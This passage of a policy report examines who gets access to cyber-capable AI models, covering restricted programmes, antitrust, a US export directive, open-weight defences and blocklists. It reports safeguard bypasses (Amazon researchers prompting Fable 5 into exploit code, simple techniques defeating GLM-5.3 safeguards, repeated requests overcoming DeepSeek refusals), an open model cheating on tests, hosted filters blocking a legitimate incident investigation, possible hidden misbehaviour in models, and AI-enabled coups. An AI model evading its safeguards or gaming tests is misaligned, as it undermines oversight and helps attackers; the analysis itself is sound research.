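Fortune (2026) reported that the testers include the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Anthropic, by contrast, named its launch partners. Without OpenAI's list, outsiders can't compare the organisations it admitted with those it left out, and have only its word that the choice wasn't arbitrary.

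OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the choice. Fortune reports that it regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI has expanded Daybreak through security companies, including Cloudflare, whose technology chief praises the partnership in OpenAI's announcement. Cloudflare already screens visitors for a large part of the web, and the partnership gave it early use of some of the strongest tools for defending the web. Smaller rivals may have to wait for them.

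### What a head start is worth

Anthropic argues for restricting access so that defenders have time to repair software before attackers have equally strong models. In June it expected many other AI companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without safeguards.

Suppose defenders know of N flaws and repair r of them a month, and attackers catch up after T months. Attackers then find N − rT flaws still open. With 10,000 flaws, 400 repairs a month and a 12-month head start, defenders repair 4,800 and leave 5,200. At 800 repairs a month, they repair as many in six months. (The repair rates are invented for illustration.) Doubling the repair rate therefore leaves the same number of flaws open as doubling the head start.

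The sum assumes that nobody discovers further flaws and that attackers would find the same ones. If attackers' models found different flaws, the repairs would protect less than estimated.

There is little evidence on what share of discovered flaws get fixed. Anthropic says that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws is now the bottleneck, but its June account gives the number of flaws found but not the number fixed. OpenAI says that Codex Security, its tool for scanning code, has contributed to fixing more than 3,000 critical and high-severity flaws. Without the number found, that figure doesn't show how large the backlog is. Both companies are reporting on their own products.

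A patch also protects nobody until people install it. Microsoft published a patch for a Windows flaw in March 2017. About eight weeks later, the WannaCry worm used that flaw to spread around the world and disrupted hospitals in England that hadn't updated their machines. If hospitals take months to install a patch, a six-month head start may leave little time to write it.

One argument for restricting access is that, if maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, admitting thousands more people to look for flaws would lengthen the queue without speeding up repairs. Defenders without access also gain something, since a small clinic that runs Linux benefits when someone else fixes Linux, but nobody in the programme will check the clinic's own booking system. Anthropic itself thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most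 advanced tools, but in June about 200 organisations had them.

A restricted programme also concentrates knowledge of unpatched flaws in a few places. WannaCry relied on an attack tool that a group of hackers had published and that is widely believed to have come from the US National Security Agency (NSA). For unpatched flaws, Anthropic publishes only a cryptographic hash of the details, a short code computed from the text that doesn't help attackers. When it later publishes the text, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic knew of the flaw when it published the hash. The hash can't protect the text itself from theft.

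OpenAI's model reached a comparable level within three months of Anthropic's forecast, sooner than the forecast suggested. However, the forecast referred to "many" companies, not one, and OpenAI also restricted its model. Defenders should probably plan for a short head start. The best test of these programmes would be whether their members repaired more flaws, and repaired them faster, than similar organisations outside.

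### Singh's antitrust objection

Companies that get the strongest defensive models early gain a head start over competitors as well as attackers. Madhavi Singh argues in *ProMarket*, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that Glasswing may violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids companies from making agreements that restrain trade.

Singh's first concern is that dozens of powerful companies, several of them rivals, exchange technical data and best practices in private. The Justice Department holds that such exchanges can be illegal even if nobody fixes a price. She also thinks a court could treat the exclusion of outsiders as a collective refusal to deal. Google can secure its browser with Mythos while a competing browser maker can't, and once attackers have similar models, the competitor's product will be the easier target. CrowdStrike gains a similar advantage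 over smaller security firms. Singh adds that nobody has explained how Anthropic decided which companies run "critical" infrastructure, or why Meta and Oracle were not included.

The refusal-to-deal argument is weak on one point, because American law generally lets a single seller choose its customers. A court would want evidence that the partners had agreed to keep others out, and the announcement suggests that Anthropic chose the partners itself. Anthropic has also admitted many more organisations since Singh wrote, though a company that joined in October had gone six months without the model. The concern about information sharing applies regardless of who was excluded, and sharing is part of the project's design.

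Under the October terms, security firms need separate approval for each service they build on Anthropic's restricted models, and they can't yet offer a product that lets customers give the model instructions directly. Anthropic meanwhile sells Claude Security, its own code-scanning product. The rule has a safety reason, since a customer could misuse such a product, but it also lets Anthropic decide what some of its competitors may sell.

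Singh suspects that the security warnings may be partly marketing, and recalls that OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 as too dangerous and that the feared harm never came. But maintainers have confirmed and patched flaws that Mythos found, which weakens the comparison.

Her modest remedy is the Justice Department's business review letter. Companies can describe a planned collaboration and ask the department to state whether it intends to challenge the plan. The review could limit what partners exchange, how long access stays exclusive and what they may use the model for. It could also stop the group's best practices from becoming standards that keep newcomers out. During the Covid pandemic the department quickly issued several such letters to medical suppliers who wanted to co-operate.

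A letter would make a lawsuit less likely without ruling one out, and it would require somebody in government to look closely at the terms. But the companies have to ask for it, and it would give a say over Anthropic's main security project to an administration that was already in a legal fight with the company.

### Could a small group use such models to seize power?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, makes the most serious argument against exclusive access. It warns that a small group could use advanced AI to take control of a country.

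A coup normally needs soldiers, officials and engineers to co-operate, and enough refusals can stop it. A group whose AI could break into communications, power systems or military equipment would need fewer people to agree. If nobody else had a comparable model, the group's opponents would also struggle to detect the intrusions and repair the damage. Restrictions that keep a model away from criminals could therefore also leave people less able to resist whoever controls it.

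Glasswing's partners would struggle to do this. They use the model through Anthropic or a cloud company, under conditions meant to expose misuse, and Anthropic can withdraw their access. They would also find it hard to keep a conspiracy secret, because there are about 200 of them in more than 15 countries and many are competitors. The danger is greater from those who control the model itself, such as a few people at the developer or a government that gets a version without safeguards before anyone else.

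Sharing the model with more independent defenders reduces this danger, and Davidson and colleagues recommend spreading such capabilities among several parties. Sharing it with everyone would bring back the risk from criminals, so the argument supports a wide and varied group of users but not unrestricted release.

A restriction on who may use the strongest defensive models can start as a safety measure and stay in place after the models become far more capable. The number and independence of the people with access therefore matter even if today's operators are honest. Still, breaking into computers isn't enough to govern a country, and nobody has shown that any developer or agency intends to try.

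### When hosted models refused Hugging Face

The intrusion of July 2026 showed that safety filters can block a defender during an emergency. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attackers' log with leading hosted models. The log contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the developers' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

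Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. AI agents built on the model worked through the log of more than 17,000 events. They reconstructed the attack's timeline, listed the credentials it had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Neither the log nor the credentials in it left the company's systems.

The company called this an asymmetry because no usage policy bound the attacker, while filters delayed the victim. It advised other defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a capable model they can run themselves. But it wrote that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it shared its experience with the developers. A filter that let through every log of attack commands would also help attackers improve their methods.

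Verified access may solve part of the problem. Anthropic's Defense Access covers responding to intrusions and analysing malware. But a company that applied only after discovering an attack might wait two days for approval, whereas Hugging Face finished its analysis in hours, so defenders would need to register in advance. Anthropic also warns that approved users may still have requests blocked.

Verification doesn't solve the other problem, which is that the developer receives the evidence. Hugging Face hasn't named the models it tried first. If one of them was OpenAI's, Hugging Face was trying to send details of the attack to the company whose agents had carried it out, though it didn't know that yet. Open-weight models are generally weaker than the strongest hosted ones, but GLM-5.2 was good enough for this job, and nobody could deny Hugging Face access to it.

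### The order of 2 June 2026

The US government also wants a say in who gets these models. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that Donald Trump first delayed an executive order that would have set up voluntary reporting of advanced AI releases, saying he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a slimmer order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

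Under the order, agencies must design classified tests of AI models' cyber skills. The director of the NSA then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

Other parts of the order spread the benefits more widely. The Treasury must form a clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing patches, which could ease the repair bottleneck. CISA must make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

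The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. It also gives companies and users no rights they can enforce in court. Because the tests are classified, outsiders can't check where the threshold lies. A developer that hopes for government contracts may find it hard to decline a voluntary arrangement.

### The directive of 12 June

Ten days later the government acted without using the order's voluntary process. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

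On 12 June, Anthropic received a directive that barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were. American export controls can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the ban covered some of Anthropic's staff. Because the company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, it cut everyone off. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, says the government most likely relied on the Commerce Department's ordinary export regulations, and calls that legal basis plausible at first sight.

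According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter didn't explain the security concern in detail, and officials gave their evidence only verbally. The concern turned out to come from researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

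Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model tested, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so the government and Amazon could check it. If the result is right, withdrawing Fable 5 took very little ability away from attackers.

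On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter with the government's help. The filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless requests more often during routine programming, so the episode still affects ordinary users even though the ban has ended.

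### Security reasons and the charge of leverage

The administration said it feared that hostile actors could bypass the models' safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to make sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Keeping dangerous tools from hostile states is a legitimate aim, and much the same fear motivated the Glasswing launch.

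Critics see a political motive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled it a "supply-chain risk", a designation never before applied to an American company. A court temporarily blocked the sanctions, which EFF calls clear retaliation. Bove cites a Politico report that the administration had also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and that chief executive Dario Amodei resisted.

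CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, sees a pattern of the administration increasing pressure whenever Anthropic refuses a request. It points out that Anthropic had followed the voluntary route, and that both the American and British governments reviewed Fable 5 before its release. The R Street Institute argues that the directive amounted to the mandatory approval system the June order had disclaimed, applied without published criteria to "a disfavored firm".

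Some facts fit the official explanation better. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Anthropic therefore wasn't the only target, although it received an order and OpenAI a request. The controls also ended soon after Anthropic changed its filter. However, weaker models that could do the same things stayed on sale throughout, which counts against the official explanation.

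This evidence doesn't settle whether sincere fear of Fable or a wish to punish Anthropic motivated the letter. Either motive could have produced it, because the letter contained no testable standard. A published threshold and written evidence would have made the motive much easier to determine.

The directive also increased the government's influence over Anthropic, whatever its purpose. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to important new models, staff to work beside government testers, a large allocation of computing power and advance copies of its threat reports. Some of this continued existing work, and safety researchers might welcome all of it. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that investors would worry about a government able to switch off its models at will. Anthropic would therefore have a reason to agree even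 to informal government requests.

People who worry about dangerous AI can see the precedent as useful. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* says the administration had never before ordered an AI company to restrict a model, and expects such interventions to become more frequent. It suggests that a government willing to do this could also stop companies from fully automating AI development. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a law sets out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. The directive had no such process, so although it showed that the government could stop a release quickly, it gave little assurance that the government would choose the right releases to stop.

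### What other countries depend on

For users outside the United States, the directive meant that officials they didn't elect could remove a tool within hours. A Canadian hospital had no contract with the Commerce Department, and Anthropic could only apologise. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, but that didn't protect British users.

American organisations also got their access back first. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to expand Mythos 5 access to its other partners, including the international ones. If attackers had obtained a similar model that month, defenders abroad would have faced them without the tool that some American companies were using again.

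The dependence continues under the October terms. A German electricity company that wants to use Anthropic's most permissive level to test its control systems has to describe its work for a review that includes the US government. In doing so, it may reveal to a foreign state which parts of its network it considers weak. Most defenders of critical infrastructure need only the lower levels, but those whose systems could do the most damage are the most likely to need the highest.

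The directive also undercuts a US government programme that has promoted packages of American AI to allies since July 2025, as Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) describes. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) compares the directive to China's use of rare earths as leverage in trade talks, and warns that countries and companies will look for alternatives.

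Switching from Anthropic to OpenAI wouldn't help a foreign buyer much, because both companies answer to the US government. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, comes from a Chinese company, which raises questions of trust. But a country that has downloaded the weights can inspect how the model behaves and keep running it on its own computers, even if the supplier or the US or Chinese government later objects.

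## Open and locally run defences

To work without a central operator, a defender needs a downloaded model, machines to run it on, current information about attacks, and people who can judge the results and act on them. Open-weight models, open-source repair tools and shared blocklists each supply some of this, but all of them leave the defender partly dependent on outsiders.

### Running an open-weight model in-house

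The defender loads the model's weights onto its own machines and connects the model to what it will work on, such as a log archive or a code repository. The model can then sort security alerts, trace an intrusion or look for flaws in the defender's software. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) lists the advantages: no data goes back to the developer, users can adapt the model to a particular job, and the developer can't change or retire it.

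Memory is the main hardware cost. A model needs roughly one gigabyte per billion parameters if each parameter takes up one byte. Compressing the parameters to four bits roughly halves that but makes the model somewhat less accurate. A compressed model with 27 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Stack. Even compressed, it needs about 1,400 gigabytes, so running it requires a server that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

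Readers discussed the same problem under Hugging Face's account of the July attack. One asked whether a small firm could investigate such an attack with a 27-billion-parameter model. Another replied that GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face had used, runs on four of Nvidia's small Spark computers, which cost several thousand dollars each. Neither offered measurements. *Open-weight models*, a more systematic page from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less.

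A defender without suitable hardware can rent an open-weight model from a hosting company. This sends the evidence off-site, but if one host refuses the work, another can run the same model. Renting is also cheap. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the cost per task at $15.17 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, at the developers' advertised prices. In-house costs depend on how busy the machines are, and a server sitting idle between incidents is expensive.

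The developer of an open model trains new versions, but a defender who runs it locally has to maintain the server and test each version before relying on it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 violated its instructions in some tests. A defender who lets such a model read logs that contain passwords should limit what else it can access.

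### How far open models trail closed ones

In one of two tests, AISI gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, 70 short tasks with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from ones suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge to ones that need ten years' experience.

AISI also tested open models in "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One range has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to finish it. AISI then compared the open models' release dates with those of closed models that had performed about as well.

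| Test | Open model | Closed model it resembled | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| 32-step range | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| 32-step range | DeepSeek V4-Pro | None (below Claude Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |

AISI summarises the lag as 4 to 7 months, but that figure leaves out DeepSeek's poor result on the range. In AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

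AISI's most important caveat is that the July result doesn't predict whether open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill AISI has seen. AISI also treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has fewer of them and a model may stall through poor planning rather than poor security skills. The simulated networks have no active defenders. The tests measure attack skills, but defenders also need models that write good patches and read logs accurately, and open models may lag by a different amount on those tasks.

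Epoch AI estimates that, since January 2026, open models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months across all abilities. That gap equals 8 points on its index of many combined benchmarks, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An October analysis using Epoch's separate cyber index put the open model GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Open models therefore seem to be further behind in security than in general ability.

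Most other tests also show a gap, but they differ on its size. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 then did better than GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

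Anthropic found a much smaller gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit flaws in part of the Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). GLM-5.3 came out about four months after Mythos Preview. But this is one benchmark on one piece of software, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that open rivals are dangerous.

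### What a lag of months means for a defender

Suppose that each month of progress lets the best model find more flaws in a company's software. The company uses an open model, which finds the same flaws L months later, and takes R months to fix each flaw after finding it. An attacker with the best model can then use any flaw that model first found in the last L + R months. An attacker with the open model finds each flaw when the company does, and can use only those the open model first found in the last R months.

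| Attacker's model | Company's model | Flaws the attacker can use | If L = 4, R = 1 | If L = 7, R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Open | 10 × (L + R) | 50 | 80 |
| Same open model | Open | 10 × R | 10 | 10 |

The company has five to eight times as many exposed flaws against an attacker with the best model as against one with the same open model it uses. But speed of repair matters as much as the open model's lag behind the best one. If the company takes six months to fix a flaw instead of one, an ordinary criminal with the same open model can use 60 flaws. That is more than an attacker with the best model could use against a company that fixes flaws in one month, if the lag is four months.

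Real progress is less steady than this. A jump like the one in April could expose hundreds of flaws in a month, and the company's open model would miss all of them until it caught up. But much of a company's software comes from elsewhere, and other people with better models may already have fixed the flaws in it. Cutting the number of flaws from 80 to 10 also may not keep out a persistent attacker, who needs only one that is usable.

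Some defensive jobs don't require the best model, as GLM-5.2's analysis of the Hugging Face attack showed. But that analysis came after the attackers had spent a weekend moving between the company's internal systems, so it is evidence about investigating attacks, not preventing them.

Open-source projects often publish a fix in their code before users receive the update, and an attacker with the same open model can use the fix to build an attack in the meantime. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Running GLM-5.3 at home wouldn't protect a Firefox user who is waiting for the update, but Mozilla could protect users by shortening the wait.

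### Repair tools from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a competition from 2023 to 2025 to build software that finds and repairs flaws without human help. It held the contest with the health research agency ARPA-H, and all seven finalists later released their systems as open source. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, describe how such a "cyber reasoning system" works:

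1. It searches a program for inputs that make it crash or misbehave, combining automated testing with language models that read the code.
2. It saves an input that triggers the flaw, as proof that the flaw is real.
3. It writes a patch.
4. It rebuilds the program, tries the saved input again, and runs the project's own tests to check that nothing else broke.

Published success rates for the August 2025 final differ. DARPA says the teams identified 86% of the planted flaws and patched 68%, while *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, from second-placed Trail of Bits, gives 77% and 61%. Both sets of percentages are based on 54 flaws found and 43 patched. The lower percentages divide by the 70 flaws the organisers planted, while DARPA's appear to divide by the 63 challenges mentioned in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. The lower percentages are the fairer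 measure of how much a system would miss.

A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152. That figure understates the cost per flaw, because a success could be a proof, a patch or an assessment of someone else's report, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw. Total spending was $359,000, or about $6,600 for each different planted flaw the teams found. The teams also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

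Few outsiders could run the released systems. The winner, Team Atlanta's ATLANTIS, needed more than 20 rented cloud machines and 42 terabytes of storage, and the organisers had shut down the cloud environment it was built for. Chin and colleagues, some of whom had worked on ATLANTIS, wrote a framework called OSS-CRS that runs such systems on a single computer. Moving each part of ATLANTIS to OSS-CRS took between one and just over four person-days.

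They then tried it on eight open-source projects, using a machine with 32 processor cores and 128 gigabytes of memory. With a limit of 24 hours per project and $50 of model use per run, it found ten previously unknown bugs, three of high severity. By publication, maintainers had fixed three of the ten, confirmed one, and not yet responded on the other six.

That trial used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4o, so an open tool on a local machine still depended on two central operators. Either company could have refused the requests, as hosted models refused Hugging Face's. OSS-CRS also accepts models on the user's own server, and users can switch to them by editing a configuration file. Chin and colleagues don't report how many bugs it finds with those models. The original contest also relied on closed models. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave participants more than $1 million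 in model credits, according to Axios.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, now hosts OSS-CRS and another of the contest's tools, FuzzingBrain. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that FuzzingBrain has found 62 flaws in 26 projects, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 and patched 36. Hosting the tools at the OpenSSF makes them less likely to be abandoned when their original teams move on.

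Lower cost is a selling point for open and locally run defences. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that companies might spend $50,000 to $75,000 hunting flaws with Claude and find little of value. Brunson makes a competing tool, and his figures aren't comparable with the cost of the $50 trial, which covered much less ground.

### People who can check the results

Automated tests miss many bad patches. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that the OSS-CRS team reviewed 630 AI-written patches by hand and found that 20–40% were wrong even though they had passed every automated check. A defender without a programmer might have installed those 126 to 252 patches. Combining several systems and choosing the patch most likely to be correct helps, but Diecks still recommends human review.

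The open-source project curl, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for bug reports after AI-written ones overwhelmed its reviewers. More recently, curl has reported that more of its incoming reports describe real flaws than before AI, according to Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026). This is good for security but gives volunteers more to fix.

Organisations with critical systems have also been slow to adopt the tools. Theori, which came third in DARPA's contest, had signed agreements with fewer than five such organisations when Cybersecurity Dive spoke to it. Some didn't understand how the tools would work on their equipment, some trusted their own staff, and others couldn't get permission. These organisations may still benefit indirectly, because the open-source components that suppliers build into their equipment get repaired.

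### Shared blocklists and pooled threat data

A local model can examine what reaches its owner but not attacks elsewhere. As the earlier pooling calculation showed, many small defenders together can see as much as one large network. Email has worked this way for decades. When a mail server receives a message, it checks whether the sender's internet address is on a list such as the one Spamhaus compiles. The server's owner decides whether to reject messages from listed addresses or just treat them with more suspicion. Spamhaus lets small non-commercial users consult its list free and charges larger ones.

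CrowdSec, a French company, makes a free, open-source program that reads a server's logs, blocks addresses that behave like attackers, and reports them to a central database. In return, the program receives addresses that other users have reported. The company earns money from premium lists. Although the code is open, the company decides which reports to believe.

MISP, a free program for sharing details of attacks, is less centralised. Each organisation runs its own copy and chooses which groups to share with. CIRCL, a computer emergency team in Luxembourg, leads MISP's development. An organisation needs someone who can interpret the reports, so MISP suits a bank or a university better than a corner shop.

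AI agents make address lists less useful because they can rent new cloud addresses, which harmless customers may also be using. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect attacking agents to vary their behaviour too, so a description of one attack will quickly go out of date. They also expect attackers to spread the work across several models and suppliers. In an attack on Mexican government bodies and water utilities that researchers discovered in February 2026, the attackers used both OpenAI's models and Claude, so neither developer's records would have shown the whole operation.

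One proposal is an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, which would combine signals from AI developers, cloud companies and other firms that AI agents depend on. It is modelled on the Global Signal Exchange, which pools reports of online scams. The same proposal includes decoy systems that defenders would set up to attract attacking agents and record how they behave. A university could run its own decoy and publish what it learned. The exchange would have a more mixed effect on power than the decoys. Small defenders would get better warnings, but the best data would come from large companies, and the exchange would also co-ordinate action against suspected attackers. No government or company has yet shown that the exchange would work.

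### When a blocklist becomes a gatekeeper

The sender of an email can't choose which blocklists the recipient's server consults, so a widely used list can block a sender almost everywhere. In 2006 an American marketing company that Spamhaus had listed as a spammer won $11.7 million in damages, after Spamhaus stopped defending the case. In 2011 an appeals court cut the award to three dollars, mainly because the company hadn't proved its losses. Some lists, such as UCEPROTECT's, can include an internet provider's whole network because some of its customers sent spam. UCEPROTECT also sells faster removal.

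A defender can limit this power by consulting several lists and blocking only addresses that appear on at least two. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of three lists contains 80% of harmful addresses and mistakenly includes 1% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent.

- Harmful addresses blocked: 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 89.6%
- Harmless addresses blocked: 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

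The two-of-three rule catches more attackers than any one list and makes about a thirtieth as many mistakes. It also prevents any single list from excluding someone on its own. But if the lists copy from one another, a mistake on one soon appears on all three, and the defender is back to an 80% catch rate and a 1% error rate. The lists therefore need separate sources. Ledger-based registries of agents have a similar weakness, since somebody still has to decide which entries to trust.

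Most small sites will accept the list their software comes with. Whoever chooses that list has much of the power that Cloudflare has over sites that never change its settings. But site owners who run open-source software can replace the list without changing anything else.

### Attackers get the same models

The most serious objection to open-weight defence is that criminals can download the model too. The developer of a hosted model can watch for misuse, ban users and improve its filters. AISI points out that developers permanently lose these options once they publish the weights, because copies run on private machines and users can often remove a model's trained refusals.

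In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic sells a closed competitor, but AISI had a similar experience with DeepSeek V4-Pro. When that model occasionally refused a task, repeating the request was enough to get past the refusal.

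Fasano and colleagues also grant that defenders can use these abilities. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Z.ai says it used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how many of the flaws have been fixed.

The disagreement is mostly about speed. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, as saying that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. He thinks the industry shouldn't release dangerous capabilities openly. The calculation above supports his point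 about hospitals, since slow repair leaves them exposed even when they have the same model as their attackers.

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) replies that restrictions provide only a short delay. It calls on governments to put their effort into faster patching and stronger systems, and criticises the Trump administration for proposing to cut CISA's 2027 budget by $700 million. In June it expected an open model to match Mythos's abilities within a year. Anthropic says GLM-5.3 came close within months, but Epoch AI estimates a longer lag, which suggests that it hadn't fully caught up.

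Even a short delay before the release of open weights gives defenders the kind of head start that Project Glasswing aims for. Developers could hold back the weights until defenders have repaired the worst flaws, but nobody can enforce that delay across countries, and a developer who wants customers has reason to release early.

The misuse objection also applies more to developers than to defenders. It is a reason for caution about future releases, but a poor reason to avoid models that attackers already have. If a hospital refuses to use GLM-5.3, whose weights are public, it loses protection while criminals can still use the model. This is true even if releasing the weights was a mistake.

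### Dependence on Chinese models

GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek all come from Chinese companies, so a defender who switches from an American operator to an open-weight model usually ends up relying on a Chinese developer. American companies also publish weights, including Cisco's Antares, a family of models that look for flaws in code, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025. But in Epoch AI's data from May 2026, gpt-oss-120b scored about 141 on the general index, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored about 152. That gap of about 11 points is larger than the 8-point gap between the best open and closed models.

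Relying on a downloaded model differs from relying on a hosted one, because the downloaded copy keeps working whatever its developer later does. But the developer can stop publishing new versions, which would do little harm at first and more as attackers' models improved. It could also have trained the model to behave badly in rare circumstances, for instance by overlooking certain flaws, and nobody can reliably rule this out by inspecting billions of parameters.

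Defenders can reduce the risk by keeping the model off the internet, checking its patches independently, and comparing its findings with those of a model from another country. Tools like OSS-CRS make it easy to swap models. Stimson argues that other countries' dependence on Chinese models is partly a result of American restrictions.

### Defences that need someone else's network

A traffic flood can defeat a defender with an excellent model. Suppose a site has a connection of 10 gigabits a second and a flood arrives at 1,000, which is far below the largest on record. At most 1% of the traffic can get through, and filtering software on the site's servers can't help, because the connection fills up before the traffic reaches the servers. Someone with a bigger connection has to remove the flood further upstream.

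A shared defence doesn't have to be run by a large company. NBIP, a non-profit foundation set up by Dutch internet providers, runs a service that diverts a member's traffic during a denial-of-service attack, filters out the attack traffic and passes on the rest. The foundation can still block legitimate visitors by mistake, but it belongs to the providers' own sector and doesn't earn money from advertising or AI agents. A small site would join through its internet provider.

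Local defenders also depend on an attacking agent's developer or host to shut it down. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on private machines, perhaps nobody can stop the agent quickly.

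## Rules that limit those who run defences

Where a defence has to stay central, laws and outside bodies can still limit what its operator does with its power.

Rules that limit those who run defences have to address wrongful blocking, as in this invented case. A three-person firm in Ghent makes Spoke, an agent that finds spare wheelchair parts for its 2,000 users. A large network's filter mistakes Spoke for a price scraper, and the agent stops working at 300 of the 1,000 shops it visits.

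At present the firm first has to work out what happened, because a blocked agent may see only an error page. It can then apply for a place in the network's directory, sign Spoke's requests, and write to 300 shop owners to ask them to change their settings. Nobody has to reply, give a reason or meet a deadline. The appeals court's ruling for Perplexity against Amazon may help the firm if somebody accuses it of hacking, but it doesn't oblige any shop to let Spoke in.

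### The WhatsApp cases

A legal duty to grant access limits a platform's power to exclude others. Competition authorities have imposed such a duty on Meta, which had let other companies' AI assistants onto WhatsApp and then shut them out.

Businesses reach WhatsApp users through an interface called the WhatsApp Business API. AI companies used it to let people message ChatGPT, or smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke, from WhatsApp. On 15 October 2025 Meta banned companies whose main service on WhatsApp was an AI assistant, and gave those already there until 15 January 2026 to leave. Meta kept its own assistant, Meta AI, on WhatsApp. The new terms, quoted in a decision by Italy's competition authority, the AGCM (2025), let Meta determine "in its sole discretion" which companies the ban covered.

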